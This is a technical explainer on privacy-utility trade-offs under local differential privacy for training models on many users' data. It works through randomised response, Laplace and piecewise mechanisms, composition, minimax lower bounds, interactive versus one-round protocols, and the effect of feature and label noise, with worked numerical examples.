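# Privacy-utility trade-offs in local differential privacy for multi-user model training

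## What local differential privacy promises and how it fits into training

Local differential privacy (LDP) is a mathematical guarantee for collecting data from people who have no reason to trust the collector. Each user's device adds randomness to that user's data and sends out only the randomised version, called a report. The collector works from the pooled reports of many users. Some uses need only simple counts, such as Apple's estimates of which emojis are popular. Training a model on the reports is harder. A classifier that predicts heart attacks from age and blood pressure has to learn how the three are related in individual people, and Qin and Bai (2026) point out in *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging* that the noise disrupts these relationships.

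The idea behind local differential privacy comes from survey research. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed letting respondents randomise their answers to a sensitive question, so that no single answer reveals the truth about the person who gave it. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) turned this into a general model of learning from randomised data, and researchers still use its definition.

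### The definition

Let M be the randomising procedure on the device and let ε (epsilon, the privacy budget) be a number that is zero or larger. M satisfies ε-LDP if, for every two inputs x and x′ that a user might hold and every set S of possible reports,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Local differential privacy guarantees that a user's true data makes any report the collector receives at most e^ε times as likely as any other data would. The bound also holds with the two inputs swapped, so the ratio is at least e^(−ε). At ε = 0 the report is independent of the data, which makes it perfectly private but useless. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000.

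The inequality has to hold for every pair of inputs, including inputs that no real user holds. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues assume nothing about how the data are distributed because an adversary with side knowledge may face a very different distribution, and a guarantee that relied on such an assumption would then fail. Side knowledge doesn't break the LDP guarantee in this way. If an adversary thinks x and x′ are equally likely before seeing the report, the odds afterwards are at most e^ε to 1.

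In *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) describe an adversary who sees one output and must decide which of two inputs produced it. The adversary can err by a false alarm or a missed detection, and ε-privacy requires (false alarm rate) + e^ε · (missed detection rate) to be at least 1, and likewise with the two rates exchanged. Adding the two inequalities shows that an adversary who starts from even odds guesses right with probability at most e^ε/(1+e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

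Under LDP, the collector may still know who sent which report. The method in *Representation Learning for High-Dimensional Data Collection under Local Differential Privacy* (2020) uses this knowledge, keeping track of real individuals' identities and randomising only their sensitive features. The collector can also learn facts about the population, which is the purpose of collecting the data.

### One yes/no answer

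Randomised response, the modern form of Warner's scheme, handles a single bit. The device sends the true answer with probability p = e^ε/(1+e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" report is therefore p/(1−p) = e^ε times as likely when the truth is yes as when it is no, which is the largest ratio that ε-local differential privacy allows. Warner's survey, as Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe it, had people answer correctly with probability 2/3, which gives ε = ln 2, or about 0.69.

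| ε | Probability of sending the true answer | Wrong answers expected per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 4,750 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2,689 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 180 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 3 |

The bottom row's ε = 8 gives a single bit almost no protection under randomised response, though it can sound like a moderate setting. The collector could take every answer at face value and be wrong about three people in ten thousand.

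At small ε each report carries almost no information about the user, but the collector can still estimate the total because it knows p, the probability that a user reports truthfully, and can correct for its average effect. If a share π of users would truthfully answer yes, the expected share of yes reports is r = πp + (1−π)(1−p), and solving for π gives π = (r − (1−p))/(2p−1). For example, if π is 30% and ε = 1, about 40.8% of the reports will be yes, and the formula recovers the 30%. However, dividing by 2p−1 magnifies any chance fluctuation in r. The divisor is 0.46 at ε = 1 but only 0.05 at ε = 0.1, which multiplies fluctuations by about 20, so the collector needs many more users to average them out.

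The same method works for a label with K possible values. The device sends the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise sends one of the wrong labels at random. With ten classes and ε = 1, it sends the true label only 23% of the time.

### Numbers: sensitivity and Laplace noise

Most training data are numbers, and for numbers the device adds noise. How much it needs depends on the sensitivity, the most that a computed quantity can change when one input replaces another. For a function f that the device computes from its data,

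Δf = max over x, x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁,

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes over all coordinates. The Laplace mechanism adds to each coordinate of f(x) an independent draw from the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential curve centred on zero, with scale b = Δf/ε. Its density at z is (1/2b)·e^(−|z|/b) and its standard deviation is √2·b. The proof takes one line. Swapping x for x′ moves the centre of the noise by at most Δf in total, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δf/b), and that is e^ε.

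For a heart rate rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the sensitivity is 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, more than the range of the data. At ε = 8 it is 0.18. If a record contains d such numbers, all of them may change at once, so the sensitivity is d. Qin and Bai give the noise scale as d(b−a)/ε for d features that each lie between a and b. In a record of ten such readings sent at ε = 1, the noise on each reading has a standard deviation of 14.

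All this assumes that the data are bounded. Sarwate and colleagues show that without bounds, even an average cannot be computed privately, because changing one entry could move it arbitrarily far and no finite amount of noise could hide every such change. The usual remedy is clipping, which forces each value, or the size of a whole vector, into a fixed range before noise is added. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide to private training, calls the choice of range critical. A wide range requires more noise, while a narrow one distorts the data.

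Many methods use a looser guarantee, (ε, δ)-LDP, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the definition. This allows Gaussian noise, which cannot satisfy the strict version.

### What training does to the budget

Training on reports that the collector already holds causes no further privacy loss, because of a property called post-processing. Any computation on the output of an ε-private procedure is itself ε-private, provided it does not go back to the raw data. A collector can therefore run through the same reports for one pass or five hundred, try ten network designs and publish the final weights without changing any user's ε. In training with a trusted party, each tuning run uses the raw data again and so raises ε, which Ponomareva and colleagues discuss at length. Post-processing also protects against attackers, since no analysis of a report can weaken the guarantee it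 had when it left the device.

The budget grows when a device sends a second report about the same data. If the two reports use independent randomness, their probabilities multiply, so the worst-case ratios multiply and the exponents add. By this rule, called sequential composition, reports with budgets ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_k together satisfy local differential privacy with budget ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues built the rule into their definition of a local algorithm, which requires the budgets of all randomisers applied to one person's entry to sum to no more than ε. A user who sends both features and a label therefore has to split the budget between them, and a user who answers 100 rounds of training at ε = 0.1 per round uses a total budget of 10. The plain sum is a worst case, and finer accounting can give a smaller total if a small δ is allowed.

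Privacy loss does not add up across users as long as they hold separate data. If a million people each send one report at ε = 1, each of them has a guarantee of ε = 1, and if their budgets differ, the largest one describes the whole collection. This is called parallel composition. Habib, Chou and Kim (2025), in *Stabilization of Perturbed Loss Function*, rely on it to conclude that privacy loss does not accumulate from user to user when they train one model on several users' data. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues use it to run many rounds of learning while keeping each user's privacy loss to that of a single round, by sending each new question to a fresh group of users so that nobody answers twice. If two phones hold the same group chat and both send reports about it, their data are not separate, and the budgets add.

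### Who sees the raw data

In central differential privacy, which is older and more common, users give their raw data to a trusted curator, who adds noise to the published results or during model training. The inequality is the same, except that it compares two datasets that differ in one entry, while LDP compares two values that a single user might hold.

NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, an explainer from the US standards agency, notes that central privacy protects only the output of the computation, so an intruder on the curator's server can read the raw data. Under LDP, the intruder finds only noisy reports. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, from an open-source privacy project, goes further and treats even an actively hostile collector as acceptable, since users apply the protection themselves. Because post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee, it also covers everything computed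 from the reports, including partly trained models, final weights and predictions.

LDP reduces accuracy because every user must add enough noise to hide their own data, and that noise accumulates when the data are combined. In the central model, a trusted curator can add noise just once, to the total. NIST concludes that the local model is useful only where the signal is very strong, as with the most popular emojis, and that people typically don't use it for machine learning. Much of the research on LDP training is an attempt to overcome this limitation. Other approaches compromise on trust. In the shuffling model, partly trusted intermediaries collect lightly randomised messages in batches and add a little more noise before passing them on, which takes less noise than the local model and more than the central one.

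### What one epsilon covers

The definition compares two inputs, x and x′, but does not specify how much data an input contains. The unit of privacy is whatever may differ between x and x′, and an ε means little unless the reader knows that unit.

For a phone with a few hundred photos on it, what the guarantee covers depends on the unit of privacy. If the unit is a pixel, ε limits what anyone can learn about that pixel's brightness, but the pixels around it may still show the face. If the unit is a feature, the guarantee covers one attribute of a record, such as blood pressure in a medical table or a sensitive part of a picture. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) uses this kind of unit, discussing the licence plate in a photo and letting a blurred version of an image count as public. If the unit is a record, x and x′ may be any two photos, so the guarantee covers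 the whole picture (and its label, if the device randomises that too). If the unit is a user, the guarantee covers every photo the person contributes. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) argues that this last choice is more demanding and more realistic, because people whose phones help train a model usually supply many samples.

In OpenDP's taxi-trip example, a per-person guarantee hides whether someone took any taxi, while a per-trip guarantee hides each trip but may reveal roughly how many the person took. The per-trip guarantee needs less noise at the same ε, which is one reason two papers can report the same ε for very different levels of protection.

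### Two meanings of "reconstruction"

Habib and colleagues measure usefulness by reconstruction accuracy. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal into a short code and then rebuilds the signal from it, and score the network by how well the rebuilt signal matches the original.

A reconstruction attack tries to recover someone's raw data from what a system has released, so a successful attack is itself a privacy harm. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) calls a mechanism robust if an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and the distribution the target comes from still has at most probability γ of reconstructing the target to within error η. Differential privacy implies this kind of robustness. The risk also depends on what the attacker sees. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) distinguishes attackers who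 see all the noisy training updates from those who see only the finished model. Under LDP, the collector always has the fuller view because it receives each user's report individually.

If the collector can decode a user's report and faithfully recover that user's signal, the result is both good reconstruction accuracy and a successful attack. A small ε for the whole record rules this out, because decoding is post-processing and can't weaken the privacy guarantee. So if a system reconstructs signals very accurately at a tiny ε, either the users' signals are so alike that a generic guess does well, or the noise protects something smaller than the record.

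### Where the noise can go

There are four natural places to add noise between a user's raw record and the trained model. The basic scheme that Qin and Bai describe adds it directly to the data, with Laplace noise on the features and randomised response on the label. *Representation Learning for High-Dimensional Data Collection under Local Differential Privacy* instead has the device encode the record as a short vector of limited size and add noise to that. Habib and colleagues put the noise in the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. They approximate it by a polynomial whose coefficients carry the user's data, and then randomise the coefficients. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD* (2025) studies adding noise to the gradients, the directions in which each user's data would push the model's parameters. Each person randomises their own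 contribution before the server sees it.

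## How much accuracy a given epsilon costs in theory

The cost is easiest to see in a yes/no survey of n users by randomised response, where p = e^ε/(1+e^ε) is the probability of a true answer. The collector can correct each report separately as well as the total. With a yes coded as 1 and a no as 0, the corrected form of user i's report y_i is

z_i = (y_i − (1−p)) / (2p−1).

At ε = 1 this turns a reported yes into 1.58 and a reported no into −0.58. Neither number is a possible answer, but the expected value of z_i over the device's coin flips is the user's true answer. The mean of all the z_i is therefore an unbiased estimate of the share of yeses among the n users.

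The correction costs variance. A report that is right with probability p has variance p(1−p), and dividing the report by 2p−1 divides its variance by (2p−1)²:

variance per user = p(1−p)/(2p−1)² = e^ε/(e^ε−1)².

This is 0.92 at ε = 1, and for small ε it is close to 1/ε². With 10,000 users, the standard error from randomisation at ε = 1 is √(0.92/10,000) ≈ 0.0096, or about one percentage point. At ε = 0.1, the standard error is 0.1, or ten percentage points, on a share that may be only 30%.

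A trusted curator can estimate the share far more accurately. The curator computes it exactly from the raw answers, and one changed answer moves it by at most 1/n, so adding Laplace noise of scale 1/(nε) is enough for ε-differential privacy. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/(nε), or 0.00014 for 10,000 users at ε = 1.

| ε | Variance per user, local | Standard error, local (n = 10,000) | Standard error, central (n = 10,000) |
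|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.100 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.0096 | 0.00014 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0014 | 0.000035 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.00018 | 0.000018 |

The ratio of local to central error grows with the number of users, n. In the local model, each user's data gets its own noise. These n noise terms partly cancel, so their sum grows like √n, and dividing by n leaves an error that shrinks like 1/√n. In the central model, the curator adds noise once, and the amount doesn't depend on n, so the error shrinks like 1/n. Going from 10,000 users to a million cuts the local error by a factor of 10 and the central error by a factor of 100.

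Even with raw answers, a sample of 10,000 people estimates a population share of 30% with a standard error of about 0.0046. The curator's noise at ε = 1 is about thirty times smaller than this sampling error and shrinks faster as the sample grows, so central privacy adds almost no error in a large survey. Local noise shrinks at the same rate as sampling error, so collecting more data never makes it negligible by comparison. Its effect is like losing respondents. To match the accuracy of 10,000 raw answers, the collector needs about 54,000 reports at ε = 1 and about 4.8 million at ε = 0.1. Statisticians also express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of raw records that would have given the same accuracy.

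### Why a cleverer scheme doesn't help much

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) showed in *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* that Warner's randomised response is an optimal way to run such a survey. Their proof technique, which also covers harder problems, concerns the minimax risk. This is the expected error when the designer picks the best ε-private randomiser and the best estimator, and the data then come from the population that is worst for that choice.

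To bound this risk from below, take two populations with yes shares of ½ + δ and ½ − δ. A collector who can estimate the share to within δ can tell which of the two populations answered. So if the reports can't separate the populations, no estimator can be that accurate. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, limit how much the reports can separate them with the inequality

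D(M₁‖M₂) + D(M₂‖M₁) ≤ min{4, e^(2ε)} · (e^ε − 1)² · ‖P₁ − P₂‖².

Here P₁ and P₂ are the two distributions of raw answers, and M₁ and M₂ are the distributions of the resulting reports. The double bars on the right mean total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any event. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one report gives, on average, for the right population over the wrong one. For small ε the right-hand side is about ε² times the squared distance, so each report carries at most about that much evidence, even if a single raw answer would identify the population.

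For ε up to about 0.66, Duchi and colleagues conclude that privacy cuts the effective sample size from n to at most 4ε²n. Setting δ = 1/(8ε√n) in their bound gives a mean-squared error of at least 1/(256·nε²) for any randomiser and any estimator. Randomised response achieves roughly 1/(nε²). The two errors scale the same way with n and ε but differ by a factor of about 256. Most bounds of this kind leave a similar gap, which matters when estimating the actual error.

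The 1/√n behaviour also relies on bounded answers. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) studies mean estimation when the variance is known only to be at most 1. Without privacy, the mean-squared error falls like 1/n, but under ε-LDP it falls only like 1/√(nε²), so a million users at ε = 1 give about the accuracy of a thousand raw records. The error falls more slowly because the best scheme clips each value to a window of half-width (nε²)^(1/4), which is about 32 in this example. Typical values lie within 1 or 2 of the centre, but the wide window requires adding Laplace noise of scale 63 to every report.

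The median's error, by contrast, shrinks at the rate 1/√(nε²) however heavy the tails, because each user only has to report one randomised bit indicating whether their value is above or below the collector's current guess.

### Many features at once

Local privacy greatly reduces accuracy when records have many coordinates, as training data do. For records that are vectors of length at most 1 in d dimensions, the average of n raw records has a mean-squared error of at most 1/n. Duchi and colleagues prove that for ε up to 1 the best locally private estimate has an error of order d/(nε²), so the effective sample size falls from n to about nε²/d.

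Adding independent Laplace noise to each coordinate gives an error of order d²/(nε²), which is worse than that rate by another factor of d. The optimal mechanism is a kind of randomised response for directions. The device first replaces its vector with a unit vector pointing in the same or the opposite direction, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the original vector. Then, with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε), it sends a random point from the half of a large sphere that faces this direction, and otherwise a random point from the other half. The sphere's radius, of order √d/ε, is set so that the average report equals the true vector. In estimates of drug-use rates from survey data, a variant of this scheme had a mean-squared error about five times smaller than Laplace noise at the same ε.

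The limit nε²/d applies to small ε. Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, extended it to every ε by treating a private report as a short message. An ε-private report can convey only about min(ε, ε²) units of information about its sender, and a d-dimensional average has d separate things to learn. If the coordinates are independent of one another, the effective sample size is about

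n · min(ε, ε², d) / d.

Take a million users and a thousand features:

| ε for the whole record | Effective sample size, order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 250 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the features are a thousand yes/no attributes, the estimated share of people with each one has an error of about 0.03 at ε = 1, compared with about 0.001 from the raw data. At ε = 0.1 the error is about 0.3, which is too large to be useful for a share between 0 and 1. Randomised response at ε = 8 rarely changes a single bit, but when the same budget covers a thousand bits, the effective sample size is less than 1% of the actual one.

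Doubling ε quadruples the effective sample size when ε is below 1, but only doubles it when ε is between 1 and d, the number of coordinates. A scheme that Duchi and Rogers describe shows why the gain is smaller above 1. Each user picks ⌊ε⌋ coordinates at random and sends each one by randomised response with a budget of 1, so the total budget is at most ε. Each coordinate then receives about nε/d reports of fixed quality, and doubling ε gives about twice as many. Once ε reaches d, each user can report every coordinate, and extra budget changes only the constant.

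The last row of the table shows why the unit of privacy matters. A method that uses ε = 1 for each of a thousand features can have a total ε of up to 1,000 for the record, and at 1,000 the formula returns the whole million. A paper on this method could truthfully report both "ε = 1" and almost no loss of accuracy. Duchi and Rogers prove that relaxing the guarantee to (ε, δ), for suitably small δ, improves the error by at most a constant factor.

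Structure in the data can reduce the error. The bound assumes that one coordinate reveals nothing about the others. Duchi and Rogers give an example of the opposite extreme, where every record is a known pattern of plus and minus signs multiplied by a single unknown sign, so each user has only one bit to hide. Randomised response on that bit gives an error of order d/(n·min(ε², 1)), so for ε of 1 or more the error grows with dimension no faster than it would with the raw data. They call exploiting such correlations a major open question.

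Sparsity is a less helpful kind of structure. Suppose only one of the d features has a non-zero mean and nobody knows which. Without privacy the error is of order (log d)/n, so d can be far larger than n. With one private report per user and no coordination, Duchi and colleagues show that the error is of order d·log(2d)/(nε²) for small ε, and estimation becomes impossible once d approaches n. Duchi and Rogers avoid most of this loss when n is far larger than d. Half of the users help to find the non-zero feature, and the other half report only on that feature, which gives an error of order 1/(nε²) that does not depend on d. This requires the collector to receive the first half's reports before the second half's.

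### Learning a model, and the number of rounds

That trick needs an interactive protocol, in which the question a user receives depends on earlier users' reports. In a non-interactive protocol, the collector fixes every question in advance, so all users can answer at once. Interaction uses no extra privacy budget if each question goes to new users, but it takes more time and engineering because the server has to stay live and wait for each batch of answers before sending the next question.

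One round is enough to estimate an average, but training methods look for the best model step by step. Gradient descent computes which way the loss slopes at the current parameters, moves a little, and computes the slope again from the new position. The one-pass method in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD* does this with one user per step.

Smith, Thakurta and Upadhyay (2017), in *Is Interaction Necessary for Distributed Private Learning?*, compare the two kinds of protocol for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no misleading local dips. Logistic regression and support vector machines belong to this class. With the parameters confined to a ball of radius 1 and the loss changing no faster than the parameters do, an interactive method of Duchi and colleagues reaches an excess loss of order √(d/(nε²)), where excess means the loss above that of the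 best possible parameters. No locally private method can improve on that rate. For one round, Smith and colleagues' own method has an error of order (√d/(nε²))^(1/(d+1)), leaving out logarithmic factors. With a million users and ε = 1, and with all constants set to 1, the formulas give:

| Parameters d | Interactive | One round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

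With a single parameter, the one-round method loses no accuracy compared with an interactive one. With ten parameters, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many users in one round, but only four times as many with an interactive method. The one-round collector can't know in advance where the best parameters lie, so the users' reports have to cover the whole parameter space, which grows exponentially with d.

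Could a smarter one-round method avoid this? Kasiviswanathan and colleagues had already found a problem that two-round methods can solve with modest data and one-round methods cannot, but it was an artificial problem about parity functions. Smith and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for one-round methods that examine the loss only near points chosen in advance. This bound covers one-round versions of gradient descent but not every one-round design. Dagan and Feldman (2021), in *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints*, closed most of that gap by proving an exponential lower bound on the data that any one-round protocol needs for convex learning in general, even for linear models with a smooth loss.

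Smith and colleagues show that a few rounds can be enough if each uses a batch of users instead of a single user. For convex losses in general, gradient descent reaches the optimal rate in about nε²/d rounds, which is 1,000 in the running example (a million users, a thousand parameters, ε = 1). If the loss is also smooth, meaning that its slope changes gradually, as with logistic loss, about (nε²/d)^(1/4) rounds suffice. In the example, that is around six rounds with some 170,000 users in each.

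Linear regression needs only one round because its squared loss depends on the data only through averages of the products of pairs of features and of each feature with the target. Every user can send noisy versions of these products once, and the collector can then estimate the best parameters. *Noninteractive Locally Private Learning of Linear Models via Polynomial Approximations* (2019) extends the one-report approach to a wider range of linear models by approximating their losses with polynomials, which also depend on the data through a finite list of averages. Dagan and Feldman's lower bound still applies to the worst cases.

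### Exact answers for data with finitely many values

The rates so far hold only up to constant factors. Nam, Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs in LDP*, compute the exact optimum, including constants, for a narrower problem. One user holds one of m possible values and sends one ε-private report. A decision-maker sees only the report, makes a decision about the unknown quantity that generated the value, and incurs a loss. The aim is to find the randomiser that minimises the expected loss, called the risk, either averaged over a prior distribution or in the worst case.

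A randomiser may use any number of different reports, but Nam and colleagues narrow the search by using properties that the risk always has. By the data processing inequality, garbling a report further can never lower the risk, since the decision-maker could have done the garbling. They therefore need to consider only randomisers that aren't garbled versions of a better one. In all of these, each possible report corresponds to a subset of the m values, and the device sends that report exactly e^ε times as often when the true value lies in the subset as when it doesn't. A list of weights on subsets then describes each of these randomisers, and for the averaged risk, linear programming finds the best list.

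With two possible values, this leaves only randomised response. Any other ε-private report about a single bit is a randomised-response report with extra noise, so it can't do better at any task. The list gets long with more values, since ten values have 1,022 usable subsets and twenty have over a million.

Symmetry shortens it again. Suppose that relabelling the values leaves the problem unchanged, as when the task is to guess which of ten equally likely categories a user belongs to. Nam and colleagues then use two further properties of the risk. The first concerns a device that picks one of several randomisers by lottery and tells the decision-maker which one it used. The resulting risk is the average of the separate risks if the problem has a prior, and in the worst-case setting it is no higher than the largest of them. This lets them average any good randomiser over all relabellings without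 making it worse. The second property is concavity: if the device hides which randomiser it used, the risk is at least the average of the separate risks. Together these leave a single family, called subset selection. The device sends a set of k values, and each set that contains the true value is e^ε times as likely as each set that doesn't. Only k remains to choose, from 1 to m−1. (Concavity can fail for the worst-case risk, so in their examples the researchers prove separately that it has the same optimum.)

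For guessing a category exactly, the best k is 1, which is randomised response with m options. Its error rate is 1 − e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1), the lowest any design can achieve. With ten categories at ε = 1, that is 77%, compared with 90% for a blind guess.

The best design depends on the loss. In another of their examples, the values lie on a circle, like the hours of a day, and small errors add less loss than large ones. The best report is then a block of neighbouring values. For 24 hours and the most informative data their model allows, the formula gives a block of ten hours at ε = 1 and four hours at ε = 4. The loss is 1 for a blind guess, 0.85 at ε = 1, 0.57 at ε = 4, and 0.5 for a decision-maker who sees the raw value.

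These results cover one report from one person. Nam and colleagues leave open whether the risk keeps the needed properties when many users report together, and their method doesn't extend directly to (ε, δ)-LDP or to data with infinitely many values, such as real numbers. For one many-user task the exact answer was already known. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limit of Discrete Distribution Estimation under Utility-Optimized Local Differential Privacy*, give the formula for estimating how common each of m values is. For large n the worst-case mean-squared error, summed over the values, is

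(m−1)² (k·e^ε + m − k)² / (n · m·k·(m−k)·(e^ε−1)²),

minimised over the subset size k. With ten values at ε = 1 the best k is 3 and the error is about 30/n. Sending a single value, as ordinary randomised response does, gives 42/n, so it needs 40% more users for the same accuracy. Raw data would give 0.9/n. The best mechanism for guessing one person's category is thus not the best one for estimating how common the categories are, even at the same ε.

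### Protecting only the sensitive values

Ordinary LDP protects every value equally, including harmless ones. Utility-optimised LDP, the setting for Yoon and colleagues' own result, protects only a list of sensitive values that everyone knows in advance. It divides the possible reports into two groups. Protected reports must satisfy the usual e^ε bound for all inputs. Every other report can come from only one input, a non-sensitive value, so it reveals that value completely.

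Yoon and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question "Have you violated a policy?", where only a yes is sensitive. Users whose true answer is yes always say yes. To give them cover, users whose true answer is no must also say yes with probability e^(−1), about 37%, at ε = 1. If 30% of users are true yeses, the collector needs a little over half as many users as with ordinary randomised response for the same accuracy. However, users whose true answer is no lose protection, since anyone who reports a no reveals it with certainty. A given ε therefore protects users less under this definition than under ordinary LDP.

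The gain is larger when there are many values and few are sensitive. For ε up to the logarithm of the number v of sensitive values, earlier work that Yoon and colleagues cite shows that the error grows in proportion to v, however many harmless values there are. At ε = 1, a medical survey with a thousand possible codes, ten of them sensitive, would have roughly the same error as a survey with only ten codes. Yoon and colleagues add the exact large-sample constant, which standard optimisation software can compute, and mechanisms that achieve it. They also show that in some settings no earlier scheme is optimal.

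### From these bounds to a neural network

If a million users each send one private gradient to train a neural network with a million parameters at ε = 1, the effective sample size n·ε/d is 1. Training would be pointless if the bound described it accurately, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

A minimax bound describes the hardest data that its assumptions allow. The gradients of real networks may be highly structured, and the example with the single hidden sign shows how far structure can reduce the penalty. The bounds don't measure how much structure a given dataset has, and a method that exploits this structure has to find it without using up the privacy budget on the search.

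The constants are also mostly unknown. Duchi and Rogers prove that suitable constants exist without giving usable values, so their formula helps compare settings (such as a thousand features against a hundred, or ε = 1 against ε = 4) but doesn't predict the accuracy of any one setting well.

Finally, the guarantees for learning assume a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex. Even without noise, gradient descent may stop somewhere other than the minimum, so Smith and colleagues' upper bounds don't apply. Their lower bounds still rule out any method that guarantees better than √(d/(nε²)) on every learning problem, because some of those problems are convex. For a particular network and dataset, the theory gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on accuracy, so only an experiment can show how much accuracy is lost at a given ε.

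## Adding noise to each user's features and labels

The most direct way to train a model under local differential privacy is to randomise the training data. Each user holds d numbers, such as age and blood pressure, and a yes/no label, such as whether they have diabetes. The user's device first rescales every number to a known range from a to b and clips anything outside it. It splits the privacy budget ε into ε_z for the features and ε_y for the label, so that ε_z + ε_y = ε. Then it adds Laplace noise of scale d(b−a)/ε_z to each feature, flips the label with probability 1/(1+e^(ε_y)), and sends all d+1 values in one report. The collector can then train any classifier on the reports.

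With ten features between 0 and 1, a total ε of 1 and a public label, the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of about 14, as calculated earlier. Qin and Bai also protect the label, and in their experiments they split the budget equally among the d features and the label. With ten features, this raises the standard deviation to 15.6, and the reported label is correct only 52% of the time.

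The noise averages out for simple statistics. The mean of one feature over 10,000 users has a standard error of 0.14, and two million users bring it down to 0.01. Relationships between features are much harder to recover. To estimate how two features vary together, the collector multiplies each user's two noisy values, and the product of the two noise terms has a standard deviation of 200. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 then takes 400 million users, and the covariance of two features in this range is at most 0.25.

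A classifier depends mostly on how each feature varies with the label, and splitting the budget equally among the features and the label is a poor way to learn this. For small budgets, the noise in a feature–label covariance grows like 1/(ε_z·ε_y), which is smallest when the label gets half of the budget. In the example, raising the label's share from one eleventh to one half makes the features noisier but cuts the standard deviation of each user's contribution from about 340 to about 115, so the collector needs roughly a ninth as many users. At larger ε, a smaller share is enough for the label, since a label budget of 4 already leaves fewer than 2% of labels wrong.

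### Reporting only some of the features

A device can pick one feature at random and use the whole budget on it instead of splitting the budget ten ways. The choice doesn't depend on the data, so it reveals nothing about them. Each feature then gets reports from only a tenth of the users, but the noise in each report has a tenth of the standard deviation and so a hundredth of the variance. The noise variance of each estimated mean falls from 200/n to 20/n. With sampling, this variance grows in proportion to d instead of d², which is the slowest possible growth for small ε.

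Qin and Bai point out that sampling features can leave the learner with incomplete information. A user who sends only blood pressure, for example, gives no information about how it varies with age. Sampling two features per user fixes this, but ten features form 45 pairs, so only one user in 45 reports any given pair, and each reported feature gets half the privacy budget. The noise variance of an estimated covariance is still lower, at about 2,900/n compared with 40,000/n when every user sends all ten features.

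### Noise with a bounded range

Laplace noise has no upper limit, so a reading between 0 and 1 may be reported as 60. *Collecting and Analyzing Multidimensional Data with Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) compares it with two mechanisms whose reports stay within fixed bounds. The paper scales each value t to between −1 and 1, so the sensitivity is 2 and Laplace noise has variance 8/ε².

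In the first alternative, from Duchi and colleagues, the device sends either +A or −A, where A = (e^ε+1)/(e^ε−1). It sends +A with probability ½ + t/(2A), which makes the average report equal to t. At ε = 1, A is 2.16, and a user whose value is 0.5 sends +2.16 about 62% of the time. The variance is A² − t². For a user whose value is 0, it never falls below 1, however large ε is, because the device still has to send a number outside the range.

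Wang and colleagues' piecewise mechanism avoids this floor. The report can be any number between −C and C, where C = (e^(ε/2)+1)/(e^(ε/2)−1). The device draws the report from a window of width C−1 around the true value with probability e^(ε/2)/(e^(ε/2)+1), and from the rest of the range otherwise. Any point inside the window is e^ε times as likely as any point outside it. At ε = 1, the window is 3.1 wide within a range of 8.2 and contains 62% of reports. At ε = 4, it is 0.3 wide and contains 88% of reports.

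| ε for one value | Laplace | Duchi and colleagues | Piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 401 | 533 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The table gives the worst-case variance of a single report. This variance is lower for the two-valued mechanism than for the piecewise one up to ε of about 1.29. Wang and colleagues also combine the two in a hybrid whose worst-case variance is never higher than either's, and is lower than both once ε exceeds about 0.61.

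In the ten-feature example, sampling reduces the variance more than these mechanisms do. With the budget split ten ways, each feature gets ε = 0.1, and even the best mechanism only halves the variance. Sampling one feature per user cuts it by a factor of ten. Doing both, so that each user sends one feature as +A or −A at ε = 1, cuts the number of users needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 17.

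### Correcting the training for known noise

The collector knows the distribution of the noise, though not the noise in any particular report, and can adjust the training for it. Without an adjustment, a regression on noisy features gives slopes that are too close to zero. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has variance 0.083, and Laplace noise of scale 10 adds 200 to that, so a regression on this one feature would give a slope about 2,400 times too small. With several features that differ in spread or are correlated, the shrinkage is uneven, and the classifier's weight vector points in the wrong direction.

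Subtracting the known noise variance of 200 from the measured variance before computing the slope removes the bias but not the random error. The collector must estimate the feature's true variance, 0.083, as the difference between two numbers near 200, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about two billion users.

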